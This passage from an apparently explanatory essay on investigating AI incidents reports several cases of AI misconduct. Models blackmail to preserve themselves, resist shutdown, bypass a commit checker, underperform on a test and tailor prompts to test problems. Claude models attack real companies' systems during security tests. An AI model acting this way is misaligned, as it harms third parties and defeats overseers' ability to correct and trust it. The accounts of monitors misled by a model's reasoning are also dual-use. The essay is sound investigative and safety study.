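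Edits can also give misleading results. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once several other motives were gone. An edit that has no effect therefore doesn't rule out the factor it removes, because another factor may be enough to produce the behavior. An edit can also remove only part of a factor or change something else by accident. In the case of the deleted script, a team might take out the instruction about saving disk space but overlook a warning in one of the logs that the disk is full.

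Investigators can also edit the model's reasoning. They delete a sentence from the chain of thought, let the model continue from that point many times, and see whether its action changes. In a long agent session, they can find the turn that decided the outcome by restarting from the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains that turn, and so on.

*Thought Branches* (2025) used this kind of resampling on four reasoning models that could blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair. The models stopped writing about self-preservation after one to four deletions, sooner than they dropped any other kind of statement. Deleting those statements hardly changed the decision to blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. The paper suggests that the talk of self-preservation was mostly rationalization. But the experiment measured the effect of written sentences, so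 it could have missed a tendency toward self-preservation that a model doesn't need to spell out.

Resampling can also show that a suspected cause explains only part of a behavior. Aditya and Gerson concluded that DeepSeek R1, another open model, deceived people in one environment to stay consistent with past behavior that the researchers had made up for it. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that*, a post about the same case, removing sentences about R1's identity reduced the deception from 46.9% to 33%. Most of the deception must therefore have another cause, unless ideas about its identity influenced R1 without appearing in its reasoning.

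### Kimi and the blocked commit

The case of Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, illustrates the whole protocol. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which the model had to add a type checker, a program that catches a common kind of coding error, to a software library. The checker would run before every commit, or saved change. The model then had to commit one small file, but the checker blocked the commit because the library already had many type errors.

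The model could fix all the errors or, against its instructions, find a way around the checker. It worked around the checker in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. These remarks suggested two hypotheses, that the model was lazy and that it had misunderstood what the user wanted.

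If the model took the workaround out of laziness, it should have done so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

The falling rate alone could also come from a model that tries to fix the errors but fails when there are too many. The remarks about effort make that less likely, and *Model Incrimination* also concludes that Kimi has a real tendency to choose actions that take less effort. The third-person question has a weakness, because a model may judge its own conduct differently. In another environment, described in the comment on *Why did my model do that*, Kimi read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80%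 of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when asked in the third person.

The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model trying to hide the workaround should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors, but Kimi did not.

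That result is weak evidence of innocence. Kimi might have recognized the test, failed to see how the choice of review could help it, or known it had broken the rules but been unwilling to hide it. A clean result is stronger evidence if the test usually exposes models that knew. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that Kimi knew, and the test wrongly flags 5% of models that didn't. If the test exposes 95% of models that knew, a clean result lowers the chance that Kimi knew to 5%. If it exposes only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 42%.

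These percentages are invented, but a team could estimate the real ones by running the test on a model that it has trained or instructed to cheat and hide the cheating. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little after a failed prediction unless they have strong reason, such as a control like this, to think the test would have worked.

### A survival drive or unclear instructions?

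Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. This resistance could reflect a drive to survive, but a drive only to finish the math problems would have produced the same behavior.

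In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined the question with a similar environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command to get each problem. The third problem came with a warning that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown. They counted a run as compliant only if the model used the command immediately, and ran each version 1,000 times.

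| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown coming after the task | 100% |

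The 7% compliance rate treats saving work or submitting answers early as non-compliance, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement, and finishing the task would not have removed its reason to resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these versions, over 500 runs each.

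Gemini's reasoning suggested another source of confusion. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and 89% of the smaller number with one, it mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

However, the successful instructions changed two things at once. They gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes seemed to treat doing nothing as the right way to comply. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million sessions.

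Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well. According to Thorstad, telling models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment and confirmed that it was less effective than theirs. They didn't test Grok 4, so their explanation is least certain for the model that resisted most. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival in any of the models, but think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

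A critic who commented on the post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the danger. Many different goals give an agent a reason to keep itself running, which is called instrumental convergence, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might serve a goal. One of the researchers replied that a model pursuing a task it was given is much less worrying than one with a lasting goal of its own, because its developers can tell it what takes priority. Both sides could accept the experimental results, but they disagree about whether instructions will keep working as models get better at pursuing goals.

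The explanation also may not extend to other settings. Another commenter pointed to Anthropic's blackmail experiments, in which most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share their priorities. Anthropic suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

### Are benign explanations the rule?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten alarming cases with benign explanations, including shutdown resistance. In another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. It complied once the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a math test whose documentation described what would happen to a model that scored too well. It had often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to underperform.

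Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help GPT-3.5, a much older model, solve math problems in general, but it often tailored the prompt to the specific practice problems. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The essay attributes the original behavior to poor judgment. But deliberate cheating might also have stopped once the model had to report on itself, so this case is less clearly benign than the others.

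The essay's cases can't provide a base rate, partly because they were chosen to support its point. Most of the behavior also occurred in tests, where a badly built setup is a more likely cause than it would be in a company's everyday work. In addition, staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind carried out at least five of the ten investigations, mostly on their own company's models. They have the best access to those models, but also the most to gain from a benign result.

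The method may also be biased toward innocent explanations. Investigators tend to treat wording that stops a behavior as evidence that the model was confused, and someone who tries enough wordings can probably stop almost any behavior. Anthropic has done the opposite, searching simulated deployments for situations in which its own and other companies' agents do harm. Neither search can show how common each motive is. To get a fair sample, a company would have to pick flagged incidents from ordinary use at random, investigate all of them and publish every verdict, including the inconclusive ones.

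### Can anyone predict the result without running it?

If a company can't rerun an incident, it may try to examine the model's internal activity instead. Interpretability tools translate that activity into something people can read, and AI companies use them in safety reports to support claims about a model's motives. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such tools help predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt.

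CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behavior and investigates it, was built to provide cases with known answers. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a second AI model picks out anything unexpected. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behavior occurs. Another model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

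In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" didn't set the maximum. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and an investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

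Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and asked whether particular edits would change the behavior. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. Opus did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

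The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked the two. The output of one tool, a natural-language autoencoder, explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behavior. The transcript already contained most of the rest.

These behaviors were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The tools may work better on more sophisticated conduct, and they have helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. Even so, in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. For example, a safety report might state that a model regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it not believed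 that, and an experiment is the best way to find out. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most such case studies never compare what the tool revealed with what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

A company might also ask the model what would have changed its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model's behavior was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so the study found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own actions. Earlier studies disagree about this, and larger models may differ. For now, an investigator has little reason to trust a model's explanation of its own behavior over one from another model with the same information.

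The experiment is often cheap to run. A CHIVE investigation cost about $1 to $2, but most of the prompts were ordinary chats. A long agent session would cost more.

### What would show that a model had a motive?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception, scheming and self-preservation in AI draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioral evidence establishes what a model does and how often. Functional evidence establishes that the behavior reliably has some harmful effect in realistic use. Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behavior happens, and it requires interventions and tests of other explanations. For example, if an agent deletes its monitoring script in 40 of 100 reruns, that is behavioral evidence, but the claim that it wanted to escape monitoring needs causal-mechanistic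 evidence.

Even the behavioral evidence can be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of responses with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested deception probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. The probes often wrongly flagged obvious sarcasm or a model reciting an actor's lines as deception.

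Critics might reply that waiting for proof of motive could be disastrous, and that industries such as tobacco used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioral evidence can justify monitoring, incident reporting and further investigation, but they object to describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled. Their position seems right for the deleted script, since the head of safety can restrict the agent's permissions today without announcing that it was scheming.

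Innocent explanations should meet the same standard. "The model was confused" is also a claim about why it acted, and a company that offers this explanation should have to test it, even if it sounds more ordinary than scheming. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this explanation for shutdown resistance by predicting which instructions would remove the resistance.

### What a rerun can't settle

A model's actions depend partly on chance, so the same starting point can lead to different results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier research on AI agents that identified this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing events. Kimi bypassed the type checker in 13% of runs, so a single rerun would probably have shown nothing wrong. If an agent deletes its monitor once in every 1,000 runs on average, a team needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing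 it happen at least once. Reruns can also show only what tends to cause the behavior, which may not be what caused it in the reported incident.

A team may also be unable to recreate the original situation, for example because the agent used outside services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the services' responses. But a poor simulation could make the agent suspicious.

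Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that only notices something artificial and one that works out what a test measures and adjusts its behavior. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and behaved almost the same in those runs as in the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Recognizing a test also doesn't always improve behavior. In one of the ten benign cases, Gemini models recognized that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. A capable model that meant harm would probably choose situations where it had a plausible excuse, leaving investigators with several explanations that fit equally well.

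The first step of the protocol depends on reasoning text that people can understand. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question correctly wouldn't be enough, because investigators would still need to know which questions to ask. Experiments can sometimes make up for the missing reasoning. CHIVE found causes for thousands of behaviors in models that weren't producing a chain of thought, although the behaviors were mostly simple.

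"Motive" may not be well defined for a model, especially if different parts of it favor different actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore uses the word for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations. By that definition, the agent that deleted its script was trying to escape monitoring if that motive also predicts what it does elsewhere, such as whether it disables monitors that don't slow it down. If no simple description predicts the agent's behavior, the company may have to restrict its permissions without determining its motive.

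## How are hidden assumptions found, and what happens when one is missed?

An investigator can rerun a model to test a premise only after someone has questioned it. The most damaging premises are often ones nobody wrote down, because everyone took them for granted. Intelligence analysts look for these with the key assumptions check. A judgment that Anthropic published in July 2026 and withdrew in September is a good test case for this technique.

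### How the check works

The group begins by writing its current judgment where everyone can see it. For the deleted script, that judgment might be "The agent deleted the script by mistake, so requiring approval for deletions will prevent a repeat."

Next, the group lists everything that must be true for the judgment to hold, including unstated assumptions. The stated premise is that the agent thought the script was leftover code. The unstated ones are that the transcript includes every file the agent read, that the agent's reasoning text reflects why it acted, and that the agent has no way to disable a script without deleting it.

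The group then challenges each premise. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the method, suggests asking why the premise must be true, how confident the group is in it, and what information would undermine it. The premise might also have been true once but be less true now. The most useful question is whether the judgment would change much if the premise were false. If the agent took the script for a duplicate instead of leftover code, it still made a mistake, so the judgment stands. If the agent read a warning that the transcript doesn't include, the judgment may no longer hold.

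IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, recommends inviting outsiders and sorting the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported. The group drops premises that the judgment doesn't need and turns weak ones into questions to investigate, such as "Did the agent open any file that the transcript leaves out?"

The first guide illustrates the method with the case of the sniper who shot people around Washington in 2002. The initial theory was that a white man with military training was acting alone and driving a white van. The suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and used a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The guide sensibly rates "acting alone" as highly likely but not certain, but the rating was made after the outcome was known.

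*Assumptional Analysis*, a paper on strategic planning, set out a similar procedure that business planners can use to uncover the assumptions behind a policy, analyze their effect and challenge them.

### Very little testing

According to Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, no controlled study has isolated the key assumptions check and shown that it makes judgments more accurate or decisions better. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that any individual structured technique corrects the errors it targets.

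The best evidence Artner and colleagues offer is one CIA paper that challenged a widely shared judgment by examining four assumptions behind it. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps, considered what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it no longer held. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views. Artner and colleagues thought this approach helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes, though it probably wouldn't suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

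They also noticed that many National Intelligence Council documents list key assumptions at the start but offer no alternative hypotheses. Such a list can look like a check even if nobody has challenged the assumptions on it.

Software can help list assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to find the assumptions in a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It produced about 30, of varying quality. The program processed the report in pieces, so it often missed evidence elsewhere in it. A current model could process the whole report at once, but someone would still have to decide which assumptions mattered.

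### What Anthropic concluded in July

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

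In each incident, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find what it was searching for and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another organization's systems, then stopped when it identified them as real.

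Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test) because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

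News outlets passed on this explanation. Axios reported the same day, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, that Mythos 5 uploaded its package believing this was part of a simulation. The next day, Fortune (2026) repeated the "operational failure" description, attributing it to the company.

Anthropic began to change its position a month later. On August 31, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated one day later and still gives misconfigured test environments as the cause.

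### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The evidence was most worrying for Mythos 5.

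Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real only three times, after about 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

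This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, and they hadn't seen the instruction about having no internet access. That instruction was a fair reason to expect a simulation, but it should have carried less weight as contrary signs accumulated. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. When outside security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

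The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published, more than 1,300 actions later, the figure was close to zero. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

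Those answers all depend on what the model said about itself. Resampling gave more direct evidence about its actions. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If it had gone ahead mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have stopped it more often.

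Only an unambiguous statement made a large difference. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

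Interpretability tools provided weaker evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, one tool's description of the model's internal activity indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive, which is reasonable because such tools did badly in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues.

Anthropic's monitoring software was vulnerable to the same error as the company's July report. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it had no access to the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it did, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being hurt.

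### The other two models

The July explanation fit Opus 4.7 even less well, because the model had described its target as a real website with real users. When researchers interrupted the attack with questions, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and, wrongly, that it was authorized to access the system 75% of the time. It almost never checked whether it had permission. Given further proof that the company was real, the model acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

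July's good news was that the internal research model had stopped. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

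Whether its targets were real affected this model's behavior, at least to some extent. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one. It also quit when they gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, using the command every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down.

### The transcripts nobody had searched

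Anthropic also assumed in its July report that its search was complete. The company had looked through 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR's outside investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

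A belief in a simulation couldn't explain the fourth case. This model never described its environment as simulated, although it did assume that the machines it attacked belonged to the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the quit command from working. Being unable to quit looks like a contributing cause, especially since the internal research model quit so readily when it could.

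Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. This search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. Claude also did the second-stage review, so persuasive reasoning in a transcript might have misled it, though it did catch the Mythos 5 case.

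### The July judgment, line by line

The table applies the key assumptions check to what Anthropic concluded on July 30. The ratings use only what the company had published by then.

| What had to be true | Evidence in July | Rating | What Anthropic found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' reasoning text showed what they believed | The text itself | Unsupported | Mythos 5's statements changed while its actions didn't |
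| Believing in a simulation was reasonable | Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but Mythos 5 had noticed signs of a real one | Uncertain | Fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be real |
| A model that knew its target was real would stop | Opus 4.7 recognized a real system in all four runs and continued | Unsupported | Opus 4.7 responded to signs about permission, not reality |
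| The newest model would usually stop | One run | Unsupported | It backed off in 5.5% of reruns |
| The search had covered every relevant run | A large number of runs, but no published check for gaps | Uncertain | It had missed a set that contained a fourth incident |
| The cause was mainly operational or mainly misalignment | Anthropic noted that the distinction wasn't sharp | Uncertain | Both contributed |
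| Safeguards on released models would have blocked the attacks | Anthropic's statement, with no published test | Uncertain | The safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three original incidents |

The last assumption was rated weak but held up. A weak rating means only that someone should investigate. The sixth is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the wording of the question. An open internet connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them. Asking which kind of failure the incidents were "closer to" encouraged readers to treat the connection as an explanation for both.

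### Would the check have caught the error?

The table looks damning partly because checking the assumptions it lists would have led to the right discoveries. A team working in July could have spent its time on other assumptions, such as whether Irregular's account of the misconfiguration was accurate or whether the three victims were the only ones. The sniper example has the same weakness.

Even so, the evidence against three of the assumptions was already in the July report. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that a system was real. It also described how Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself out of believing the internet was real, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The claim about the newest model rested on a single run, and the only evidence of what the models believed was their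 own statements.

A good check would probably have raised the question of whether the search had gaps. But to find the missing transcripts, someone would have had to compile the list of runs in a second way, as staff eventually did for another reason.

The check also couldn't have produced the September findings in a week, since those took many experiments. It could still have changed the wording. Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which was a good reason to publish by July 30. But the affected companies needed to know what had happened to their systems, not what Claude had believed. Anthropic could have written that the models *said* they were in a simulation and that it didn't yet know whether this explained their actions.

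Researchers could run a fairer test by giving the July report to people who haven't heard about the September one. Half of them would use the key assumptions check, and the researchers would count how many in each group question the models' stated beliefs. They should also count how many sound assumptions each group flags, because a technique that casts doubt on everything wouldn't help a team with a deadline.

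### Between a mistake and a knowing violation

The revised finding doesn't fit neatly into either category. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was, stronger signs that the systems were real should have made it more cautious. If it had known all along that it was attacking real systems, a sentence telling it so shouldn't have stopped it.

The model may have needed near-certainty that the internet was real before it would stop, which would fit both results. If so, signs that the internet might be real only moved it from "simulated" to "possibly real", which wasn't enough. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". That is close to recklessness, but the model's reasoning also seems biased, since it appears to have explained many of those signs away instead of openly accepting the risk. Opus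 4.7, by contrast, was mistaken about its permission and reckless in not checking.

None of this amounts to scheming. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, although the model gave contradictory answers when questioned.

In August, Anthropic asked whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they had reached real systems. The September assessment makes this seem more plausible for Mythos 5 but does not establish it. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its own account. They still trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or interpretability, because they have more experience interpreting the first two. They therefore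 still make a weaker form of the assumption behind the July error, though the company now has other evidence to compare it with.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in training either. Some early exercises rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic left these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers omitting them a mistake that probably contributed to the behavior.

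It is also unclear how much better the newer models are. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had stated that the environment was fake, which was true in these tests, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet.

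### Assumptions to test in other AI incidents

Several of the premises that failed in this case are common in reports of AI incidents, and most are fairly cheap to test:

- *The transcript is complete.* Compare it with records kept elsewhere, such as network logs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer has analysts ask whether an intercepted conversation is verbatim, a summary or a snippet of a longer one, and the same question works for a transcript.
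- *The model's reasoning explains its action.* Change the fact that the model gives as its reason and see whether it acts differently.
- *The model couldn't have known better.* Show the same evidence to a fresh copy, with and without the original instructions.
- *The model behaved typically.* Rerun it many times from the same point, especially if the report relies on the model having done the right thing once.
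- *The search found every case.* Compile the list of runs from a second source, then hide some known or invented incidents in it and count how many the search finds.
- *The test environment was sealed.* Try to reach an outside system from every machine the model can use.
- *The model could have stopped.* Check that the quit command works and that the instructions allow the model to use it.

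## Do appointed critics, outside investigators and pooled judgments improve the verdict?

People who have already reached a verdict are badly placed to find its flaws, so intelligence agencies sometimes ask someone else to challenge it. The critic may be a colleague playing devil's advocate, a rival team or an outsider. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for outsiders at METR.

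### Devil's advocates and rival teams

In the CIA primer's version, a devil's advocate takes one strongly held view and builds the best case for a different explanation. The advocate writes down the prevailing judgment and its assumptions, picks the assumptions that look weakest, and rechecks the evidence for gaps, doubtful sources and signs of deception. The people who hold the view then have to answer the rival case. If a safety team has decided that its agent deleted the monitoring script by mistake, the advocate might argue that the agent had opened the script, seen what it was for and left the deletion out of its summary.

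Team A/Team B suits a dispute in which both views already have supporters. Each team takes one hypothesis, gathers the evidence for it and writes the strongest case it can. The teams then present their cases to each other, ideally before a neutral panel that can question both. This takes far longer than devil's advocacy, so it makes more sense for an argument that has lasted weeks than for a decision due tonight.

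Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of business decisions. Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled studies in which participants received an expert's recommendation alone, the recommendation with a critique, or a full counterplan built on opposite assumptions, the method closest to Team A/Team B. Participants who received the critique did better than those who received only the recommendation, but the counterplan had no clear advantage over the recommendation alone. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared critiques and counterplans with ordinary consensus-seeking and found that the consensus groups made worse recommendations but were happier with them and more eager to keep working together.

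An assigned critic may also be easy to ignore. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone openly played devil's advocate. The study tested three versions of the role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any type of advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found that people who heard a role-played advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

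These findings are compatible. An appointed critic seems better than none, and a colleague who really disagrees is better still. A head of safety should therefore find staff who doubt the verdict and give them time and access to the logs before asking anyone to argue a view they don't hold.

### The critics of 1976

But choosing critics because they disagree can go badly wrong. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders use the agency's secret evidence to write a rival assessment of Soviet forces. Critics had complained for years that the CIA's estimates understated the Soviet threat. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members were already known for taking a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

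In 1976, Team B, a panel of outside experts, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated the Soviet threat. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. A Senate committee later complained that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion.

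Heuer advised analysts to keep deception on the list of hypotheses even when they had found no trace of it. Team B went further and treated the lack of evidence as support for the hypothesis. An AI investigator with the same outlook could take a clean log as proof that the agent hides its misconduct. A panel of engineers who want to ship the product could make the opposite error just as easily. It is safer to pick critics from both camps and have them write down, before they see the evidence, what would change their minds.

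### Imagining that the verdict was wrong

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for plans. A leader tells the group that the plan has failed completely, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the group decides which problems it can fix.

The method is easy to adapt to a verdict. The head of safety might say, "It's six months from now, and we've learned that the agent deleted the script to escape monitoring. How did we miss it?" One engineer might write that nobody checked whether the agent had disabled other monitors, and another that the transcript ended too early. The team can check both points that afternoon. Unlike devil's advocacy, the exercise doesn't leave one person to argue against everyone else.

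In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article on the premortem, Klein claimed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim refers to *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which doesn't support it. In those experiments, people explained events that were certain or uncertain, and past or future. Certainty mattered more than timing, and people gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but didn't test whether they were correct.

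Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself on 178 people, who assessed a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. They randomly assigned each person to use a premortem, a general critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, or no technique. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether people had been overconfident. Less confidence would have improved Anthropic's July statement about what its models believed, but it would do harm if it made a team hesitate over a correct finding of sabotage.

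### Six days at OpenAI

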